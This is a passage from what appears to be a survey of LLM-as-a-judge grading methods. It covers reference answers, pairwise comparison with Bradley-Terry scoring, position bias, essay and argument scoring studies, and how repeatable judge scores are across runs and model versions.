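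How strictly to apply the reference material depends partly on the judge. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which let the judge credit valid alternative steps, with a strict one that penalised any departure from the marking scheme. The flexible instruction gave o3 a lower error (0.96 against 1.10), while Gemini and o4-mini had lower errors with the strict one. They conclude that weaker judges need stricter instructions. But all three judges ranked the proofs better with the flexible instruction. The strict one helped Gemini and o4-mini by lowering their generous scores, which a simple adjustment of the scores could also have done.

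Another remedy is to supply more than one correct solution. For proof problems, the mathematics testing platform MathArena, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives a language model several reference solutions and has it write a detailed rubric from them. This covers more routes to a proof, but the MathArena team found that small phrasing problems in the rubrics often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with human graders.

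### Tasks with no single right answer

For essays, a reference answer can't work as a key, so Yeadon and colleagues also tried scored examples. Their material was 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people had marked every script. The judges marked the essays blind, then with a guidance scheme listing relevant content, then with the scheme and five example essays with their human marks. The figures below are for the average of the five judges' marks, except for the mean mark, which pools them:

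| Condition | Mean mark out of 100 | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance scheme | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Scheme and scored examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The scored examples brought the judges' error below 6.8 marks, the average gap between two human markers, but did not make the judges better at telling good essays from bad ones. The examples had human marks between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, so they mainly led the judges to give about 13. A judge that gave every essay 13.4 would probably have done about as well, although such a judge, like one that gives every essay a 4, cannot tell essays apart.

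Random variation in the judges' marks doesn't explain their lack of correlation with the human marks. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no script the same total in all six runs, but its rankings were fairly stable, correlating at more than 0.8 between runs.

The human markers also agreed little with one another, and their rankings correlated at only 0.054 on average. If that figure is accurate, even a judge that measured essay quality perfectly would correlate at only about 0.47 with the average of five markers. With 55 scripts, the confidence interval for the blind marks' correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.34, so the experiment can't distinguish a mediocre judge from a useless one. It does show that scored examples can remove nearly all of a judge's severity without improving its ranking of the essays.

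## Pairwise comparison and how verdicts become scores

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of severity, because a judge model that only picks the better of two answers is equally harsh on both. But the verdict doesn't determine what mark either answer should get. If one student's answer about ice beats another's, both may deserve 4 or both may deserve 0.

The second answer can come from another candidate, or it can be a fixed reference answer used for every candidate. Either way, a score requires many verdicts.

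### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn verdicts into scores is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i-\theta_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose a candidate beats the reference in 73 of 100 comparisons. The gap in strength is ln(0.73/0.27), so the candidate is about 1.0 above the reference. Another candidate that wins only 27% of the time is about 1.0 below it. The model then predicts that the first candidate would beat the second 88% of the time, although the two were never compared directly. With many candidates, a program searches for the strengths that make all the observed verdicts most probable.

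When the candidates are chatbots, the win rate is calculated over many questions. For a single essay, it has to come from repeated runs or from the token probabilities of the verdict, so the score gap between two essays measures how sure the judge is rather than how much better one essay is. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, a judge might prefer the clean one on every run, which would produce a very large gap between essays of nearly equal quality.

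The scale also has no fixed zero, since adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction. Converting strengths into marks therefore requires some answers whose marks are already known.

### The choice of reference

A fixed reference gives little information about answers far above or below it. A candidate 4 points stronger than the reference wins 98.2% of comparisons and a candidate 5 points stronger wins 99.3%. After 100 comparisons each, chance could easily put them in the wrong order. The standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

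$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons it is 0.20 for a candidate as strong as the reference, but 0.75 for the one that is 4 points stronger.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how the choice of reference affects rankings on Arena-Hard, a set of 750 user requests. They used each of 22 chatbots in turn as the fixed reference and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, whose ranking had 5 of the 231 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. The worst was o3, the strongest chatbot in the set, whose ranking had 21 in the wrong order. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other chatbot, so those requests didn't help rank the others.

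A request is informative, meaning it helps separate two chatbots, only if their verdicts against the reference differ. That happened in 45% of cases with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the best reference on this measure. Detecting that one chatbot beats another on 55% of the informative requests takes 617 of them, or about 1,370 requests in total with o3 as the reference. Arena-Hard has slightly more than half that many requests.

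Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst references differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their rank correlation with human votes, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. This comparison somewhat overstates the reference's importance, because there were 22 references and only five judges, and the extremes of a larger group tend to lie further apart. Still, avoiding the strongest and weakest candidates as references takes no extra effort.

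### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair avoids the problem of the reference, but $n$ answers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Comparing 30 essays this way takes 435 comparisons, while scoring them separately takes 30 prompts. For the 22 chatbots, the full ranking took 173,250 verdicts from each judge.

A ranking doesn't need every pair to be compared, though. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) place a new chatbot in an existing ranking by matching it with opponents near its estimated strength, much as a binary search finds a position in a sorted list. In a ranking of 20, this takes 5 matches instead of 19, each over the whole set of questions, and the results were nearly as good. Another option is to compare a random sample of pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest.

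### Position bias

Judge models often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had five models choose the better of two student essays, then choose again with the order reversed. Reversing the order changed 10% and 17% of GPT-4o's verdicts on the two essay collections, and 43% and 51% of those from the much smaller Mistral-7B.

One can treat this bias as a bonus $b$ added to the strength of whichever answer comes first. Suppose A is 0.5 stronger than B and the bonus is 1. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. This is why researchers ask in both orders and average. (Averaging the log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, instead of the probabilities would cancel the bonus exactly.)

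Averaging works less well with bare verdicts. At temperature 0, this judge would pick the first answer in both orders, so the two verdicts would average to a tie and A's real advantage would disappear. It is better to use the probabilities if the provider reveals them.

Asking in both orders matters most for a single decision between two answers. In a large ranking with randomly ordered pairs, the bonus from position falls on all the answers about equally and mostly adds noise. Shibata and Miyamura gained little from doubling the number of prompts to use both orders: Mistral-7B's QWK rose from 0.510 to 0.536 on the collection where it was most erratic, while GPT-4o's went from 0.648 to 0.645.

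### Circular verdicts

A judge may pick A over B, B over C and C over A. This can happen if it applies a different standard to each pair, such as accuracy, then clarity, then brevity. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this cycle because it assigns a single strength to each of the three. If each preference holds 70% of the time, the model gives A, B and C the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

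Xu and colleagues counted such circles by comparing three chatbots at a time on the instructions in AlpacaEval, showing the judge each pair of replies in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced a circle, and the share was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23%, only slightly better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the replies but produced more circles.

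Averaged over all instructions, the verdicts on 20 chatbots contained no circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), but the win rates were not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When each chatbot was compared with all the others instead of with one fixed reference, the ranking disagreed with human votes on 13 of 190 chatbot pairs, down from 17.

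The largest set of measurements is SAGE, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. SAGE measures the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, and the smallest number of each question's 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

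The second measure looks like a count of circles, but mostly it isn't. Every pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, whether or not it belongs to a circle. Subtracting those changes leaves the contradictions that order alone can't explain:

| Judge | Pairs that changed with order, easy | Pairs that changed with order, hard | Verdicts to change out of 30, hard | Required by order alone | Remainder |
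|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.87 | 7.53 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

The main problem for these models, then, is that verdicts change when the answers swap places. Circles among stable verdicts are rare. Some of the changes are random, since verdicts can also flip between runs of an identical prompt. Many probably do little harm, because six answers from the same model are often about equally good.

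The students' figures aren't directly comparable with the models'. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their figures include disagreement between people, while each model is compared only with itself.

Judging all 15 pairs for a question with the same written rubric reduced how often verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped by 16%. It also reduced the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking by 11%. This supports Feng and colleagues' explanation that judges shift their criteria from pair to pair, although most of the inconsistency remained. Removing the written explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, consistency fell most for weaker judges, while a few strong judges stayed as consistent or improved.

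### Essays

Consistent verdicts are useful only if they also agree with human scores. In 2024, Yinhong Liu et al. and Adian Liusie et al. popularised pairwise comparison for judging machine-written text, arguing that it matches human preferences better than separate scores do. LCES (LLM-based Comparative Essay Scoring) applies pairwise comparison to student essays.

Shibata and Miyamura sampled 5,000 pairs of essays and asked an LLM for a one-sentence reason and a verdict on each pair, with the essays shown in both orders. They then trained a small neural network called RankNet to give each essay a strength that fits the verdicts, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and rescaled the strengths to span the marking scale. The essays came from ASAP, a collection of school students' essays, and from TOEFL11, whose essays were written by learners of English and marked low, medium or high.

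They compared LCES with two methods that score each essay separately. The plain method gives the judge a rubric and asks for reasoning and then a score. Multi-Trait Specification (MTS) scores several traits of the essay, each with its own rubric, and combines the results. These are the averages over eight essay topics for two of the five judges:

| Judge and essays | QWK, plain | QWK, MTS | QWK, LCES | Spearman, plain | Spearman, MTS | Spearman, LCES |
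|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASAP | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAP | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 | 0.245 | 0.574 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o, TOEFL11 | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 | 0.285 | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOEFL11 | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.712 |

On ASAP, comparison clearly ranked the essays better. On TOEFL11, with GPT-4o as the judge, LCES beat MTS by 0.113 in QWK but only 0.035 in Spearman correlation, so most of the QWK gain came from a better fit to the marking scale. With Mistral-7B, which changed half its verdicts when the essays swapped places, MTS beat LCES on TOEFL11 (0.594 against 0.536).

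The largest gain is also the least informative, because the plain prompt it is measured against had failed almost completely. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites this gain, a rise in Llama's QWK from 0.021 to 0.633, as an example of what comparison can do. But separate trait scores had already brought Llama's Spearman correlation to 0.653 on the same essays.

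LCES had two further advantages. Each essay was compared several times, and Yamauchi and colleagues found that averaging over more judgments also helps when a model scores each text separately. RankNet also receives a numerical representation of each essay, so it can learn what the winning essays have in common. With the same verdicts from GPT-4o, RankNet beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. The results therefore support the whole LCES system more strongly than pairwise prompts alone.

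### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament needs only $n-1$ matches to find the best of $n$ answers, but it hardly ranks the losers, since half are eliminated in the first round. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, address this by having the judge see both answers in each match and give each its own score, instead of only picking the better one. The answer with the higher score advances, and each answer's final score is the average of its scores across matches.

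Three Llama models judged 1,120 machine-written answers to university exam questions and 2,100 machine translations, all of which also had human scores. The average Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.405 when the models marked each answer alone, 0.441 when they compared answers in a knockout tournament, and 0.475 when they judged each pair in the tournament in both orders.

That average combines gains on exam questions with a loss on translations. When each pair was judged in both orders, the knockout raised the 3-billion-parameter judge's correlation on individual exam questions from 0.365 to 0.558 and the 70-billion-parameter judge's from 0.615 to 0.648. On translations, the larger judge's correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a large model can judge a translation well enough alone, and that a rival translation only adds noise. Exam answers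 are different because a rival answer may contain a fact that the judge lacks, as a reference answer does. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one large judge and two kinds of material, so it remains a guess.

### Philosophical and political arguments

Comparison seems well suited to arguments, which have no answer key and no obvious scale. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on 1,271 arguments from online debates on 20 topics. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (how far an argument helps to resolve the disagreement). Each model judged the same pairs three times, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to the majority verdicts.

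They used three prompts. Zero-shot named the quality to judge, few-shot added three pairs with human verdicts, and "chain-of-thought" listed finer questions to consider, such as which argument has more relevant premises. These are Spearman correlations with the human ranking:

| Judge model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | "Chain-of-thought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.441 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.466 | 0.459 | 0.443 |
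| Olmo2-32B | 0.377 | 0.295 | 0.380 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.201 |
| Llama-8B | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.056 |
| Mistral-22B | −0.094 | −0.053 | −0.084 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.223 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The "chain-of-thought" prompt did worse than zero-shot for eight of the 12 models, but this result is little evidence about the effect of reasoning. The prompt asked the models to reason internally and output only a label, so in effect it asked for a direct verdict with a longer list of criteria.

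The best result, 0.477, is hard to interpret because only one crowdworker compared each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would agree. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B and call the agreement moderate. But they report a kappa of about 0.43 for a judge that always answers "A", and the usual formula gives such a judge 0. The plain percentages are a safer guide, with Llama-70B matching 52.9% of the human verdicts, compared with 46.9% for always answering "A".

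The description of the experiment doesn't mention swapping the order of the arguments, and position bias probably explains the worst results. Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B picked "B" unusually often. Their choices still matched many human verdicts but carried almost no information about which arguments were strong, so their rankings had a correlation of about zero with the human ranking.

At most 7.75% of pairs received three different labels in three runs. This figure understates how much the verdicts varied because it leaves out pairs where two of the three labels matched. Mistral-22B with the few-shot prompt produced the 7.75% figure, and it gave only 35% of pairs the same label every time. Four of the smallest models repeated their label for every pair in all three runs, even at temperature 1. This is so unlikely with random sampling that the runs probably weren't independent.

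### Choosing between verdicts and scores

None of the models scored the arguments separately, so the experiment can't show whether comparison was the better choice. Wang and colleagues' test on RewardBench is fairer because the same judge did both tasks. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o was most accurate when it compared responses directly, but more than half of comparison's lead over ordinary scores disappeared once expected scores broke the ties. Comparison can be the worse choice for a small judge, as it was for Prometheus without an explanation.

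Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can also lead to different verdicts. Feng and colleagues checked whether the answer with the higher average score over two runs, when scored separately, also won the comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, it did in 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. Tied scores may explain part of the gap, and without human labels on these pairs, we can't tell which style was right.

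Comparison is most useful for picking the better of two similar answers or ranking a large set with a capable judge. It is poorly suited to exams, where the score has to mean something on its own, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out. For example, LCES gives the weakest essay in a set the lowest mark on the scale, even if every essay is good. Scoring an essay separately, or comparing it with several reference answers marked above and below the pass mark, is a better way to tell a student whether it passes.

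## Why the same prompt gives different scores on different runs

An essay near the pass mark can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the essay, the grading prompt and the judge model stay the same. In one run, a judge model scores every answer in a set once. Run-to-run variation is the change in scores between runs that differ only by chance.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling at temperatures above zero, which adds randomness to the score and, in chain-of-thought scoring, to the reasoning.

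Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but scores can still differ between runs. In *MÖVE*, a test of language models for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini as a judge ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for a single answer still had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05.

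The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, but it calculates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A language model adds a great many numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

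A judge's scores can depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests in groups called batches, which are larger when it is busy, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the main reason can't be the one people often give, that graphics chips do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. When the company repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

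Thinking Machines sent a model 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The repeatable version took 42 seconds in a speed test that the ordinary version finished in 26.

Such small changes matter only where two tokens are almost equally probable. This can happen only at the numeral in a direct score, but at hundreds of places in a written assessment, where one changed word may alter the rest of the reasoning. Direct scores should therefore be more repeatable than CoT scores at temperature 0, although many changes of wording will not affect the CoT score.

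### Changes to the model itself

Most people use judge models that run on a provider's servers, and the provider can update the model or its software without changing the name. Unlike run-to-run variation, an update can move the scores of all answers in the same direction. Runs made after the update will agree with one another as well as earlier runs did, so only a comparison with older scores will reveal the change.

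*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how far scores move between named versions of a model. Twelve judge models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. The smallest of the five version changes moved scores by 19 points. These versions had different names, so the figures suggest how far scores could move if a provider updated a model without renaming it, but not how often that happens.

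The remedy is to rescore a fixed set of answers from time to time. Sunkavalli calculates that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100. During the study, a regular check with 12 fixed essays revealed that one judge, Sonnet 4, had stopped responding because the provider had restricted access to it.

### Measures of run-to-run variation

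The plainest measure is the standard deviation of each answer's scores. If $x_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ on run $j$, $\bar x_i$ is its average and $k$ is the number of runs, then

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2}$$

It is in marks, so a teacher can see at once whether it matters.

For verdicts such as "A", "B" or "tie", the flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. With $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ verdicts of each kind in $N$ runs,

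$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate, which is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If a judge picks A on 80% of runs and B on 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will differ $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the differences within answers to the differences across the whole set:

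$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two runs of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the set. Alpha is 1 if every run gives identical scores and about 0 if the runs agree no better than chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can do the same job with runs in place of graders:

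$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance of the answers' true averages and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between runs of one answer.

Both of these depend on how much the answers differ, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a judge marks two sets of four answers from 0 to 4, three times each:

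| | Mixed answers | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for answer 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Marks for answer 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Marks for answer 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Marks for answer 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Average standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Average flip rate | 17% | 17% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| ICC | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The marks vary equally in both sets, but alpha and the ICC are much lower for the similar answers because a one-point change is large compared with the differences between those answers. That matters if the aim is to rank them, but a low alpha doesn't by itself show that a judge is erratic.

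### Why experiments disagree about repeatability

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reported some of the lowest agreement between runs. Three open models judged the same material three times with sampling switched on. On MT-Bench, where the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie, alpha across the runs ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. Human raters had an alpha of 0.478 with one another, only slightly lower than Qwen3-32B's alpha across its own runs.

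Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost the opposite on the same benchmark. They ran 17 judge models three to five times at temperature 0 and made sure the software didn't return stored replies. Alpha averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.888.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used more runs on fewer questions. For each of 29 questions, two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two good answers 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

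The steadiest scores come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of models that turn harmful after narrow training. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 sentences completed by such models on how well they fit human values, using a scale from 0 to 10. Over three runs at temperature 0, it gave 94% of the sentences the same score every time.

| Experiment | Judge model | Task | Temperature | Repeatability |
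|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B | A, B or tie (MT-Bench) | above 0 | alpha 0.265 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | A, B or tie (MT-Bench) | above 0 | alpha 0.563 |
| Norman and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A, B or tie (MT-Bench) | 0 | alpha 0.954 |
| Norman and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A, B or tie (MT-Bench) | 0 | alpha 0.935 |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 10, all answers good | 1 | ICC 0.58 |
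| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 to 10, all answers good | 1 | ICC 0.77 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 10, answers of all qualities | 0 | ICC 0.977 |

Two closely related Llama models scored 0.265 and 0.954 on MT-Bench. Temperature is probably the main reason for the gap, but the prompts and the selection of conversations differed too. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited extended thinking, which leaves less reasoning to vary.

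Yagubyan tested temperature more directly by repeating the comparisons at temperature 0, ten times per question. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A small part of the fall comes from using ten runs instead of 50. When a judge is equally likely to give either verdict on a question, one verdict will usually lead by chance. That lead is proportionally larger with fewer runs, so the expected flip rate is 38% with ten runs and 44% with 50.

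Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to inexact computation on the provider's side. Position bias is at least as likely a cause, because the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A judge that always preferred the first answer would flip about half the time, even if its computation were repeatable. So these flip rates reflect both chance and the effect of order.

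The range of answer quality matters as much as the temperature. Schreiber and Goldstein chose roughly equal numbers of sentences with low, medium and high scores, which tends to raise the ICC. Nearly all of Yagubyan's answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the answers' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.67. If the true averages had had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.92.

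In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on news summaries, the two newer judges gave repeatable scores for coherence and factual consistency, but not for fluency. The same effect probably lowered alpha for fluency, since most machine-written summaries are fluent and differ little in that respect.

The scale also affects how consistent the results are between runs. A change from 8 to 9 out of 10 is small, and both alpha and the ICC count it as a small disagreement. When a judge can only answer "A", "B" or "tie", a slight shift in how it rates two similar answers can reverse the verdict.

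Some models also score the same material more consistently than others. In Yagubyan's experiment, the ICC was 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's simplest task, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to be generally consistent, with an alpha above 0.9 on both of the benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used. Raising its temperature to 0.3 also barely changed how it ranked Schreiber and Goldstein's sentences (Spearman correlation 0.96).

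### What averaging repairs

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ runs with independent errors, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single run, measured by the ICC:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

It follows from the ICC, because averaging $k$ runs divides $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ by $k$ and leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ alone. The square root of $R_k/\rho$ is the factor by which averaging raises the correlation with human scores, which the section on reasoning used to explain Yamauchi and colleagues' gain from five runs. Solving for $k$ gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability $R$:

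$$k = \frac{R(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R)}$$

| Reliability of one run | Average of 3 runs | Average of 5 runs | Runs needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 21 |
| 0.58 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 7 |
| 0.77 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 0.977 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

The formula applies to average scores. For verdicts, one takes a majority vote instead. Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took a majority vote over 11 runs on average.

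A vote needs as many as 11 runs because the flips were concentrated in some of the questions. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions above 20%. If every question had the average flip rate of 13.6%, a vote of three runs would find the majority verdict 95% of the time. On a question with a flip rate of 40%, even a vote of 11 finds it only about 75% of the time. Running every question equally often is therefore wasteful. A few runs will settle the clear cases, and those that remain split could be recorded as ties.

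Averaging can bring a judge closer to people as well as making it steadier. On the summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier had judged as consistent or inconsistent, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of summary:

| Judge model | One run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
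| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off sampling harms performance. But the loss compared with an ordinary run is only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and single runs had standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearer disadvantage is that every run then gives the same score, so voting can't add the 1.2 to 2.5 points it otherwise would.

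### What averaging can't repair

Averaging scores over several runs removes only the errors that change from run to run. A judge that scores too harshly does so on every run, and Sunkavalli's essay audit shows that such constant errors can be large. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The 12 judges gave only numbers, at temperature 0.7. Nine of them reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs.

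Yet the average scores of these repeatable judges were up to 219 points apart. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows how careful the markers were, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on those marks. On a set of American school essays, two trained raters differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judge models were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

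Sunkavalli also split the variance of the Brazilian scores into its sources, and from these figures one can work out what repetition would achieve. The table gives the variance that would remain in an essay's score, measured from the average that judges of this kind would give it:

| Source of the difference | One judge, one run | One judge, ten runs | Ten judges, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
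| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 4,048 | 405 |
| Judge's reaction to the essay topic | 245 | 245 | 25 |
| Judge's reaction to the particular essay | 3,471 | 3,471 | 347 |
| Chance between runs | 1,877 | 188 | 188 |
| Total | 9,641 | 7,952 | 964 |
| Typical difference in points (square root) | 98 | 89 | 31 |

Averaging ten runs of one judge reduces the typical difference only from 98 points to 89. Averaging ten different judges would reduce it to about 31, if they differed from one another as much as these 12 do. But the 12 judges scored the essays an average of 88 points below the human marks, and averaging their scores would not remove that error.

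Human scores can help correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 essays with human marks, subtracted it from the judge's scores, and tested the result on other essays. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap from the human mark) fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreement about particular essays, which neither more runs nor a constant correction can remove.

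Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order does not remove position bias either. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992. Yet when the two answers were swapped, it changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

Averaging also can't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the comparison prompt, meant to be equivalent, and ran both versions 20 times on ten questions with each judge. The majority verdict changed for 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. Judging by how well 20-run majorities matched the 50-run ones, chance alone would probably have changed about one, so the prompt seems to have had a real effect. However, the new version also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed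 more than the wording.

Changing the judge model can affect scores more than rerunning the same one. When Dalerci and colleagues gave the same 200 answers to three judges from different companies, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between runs of GPT-4o mini. For faithfulness to the source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the answers. It tended to reject claims that the source only implied, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted them, so someone has to decide which standard is right.

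### Disagreement between runs as a warning sign

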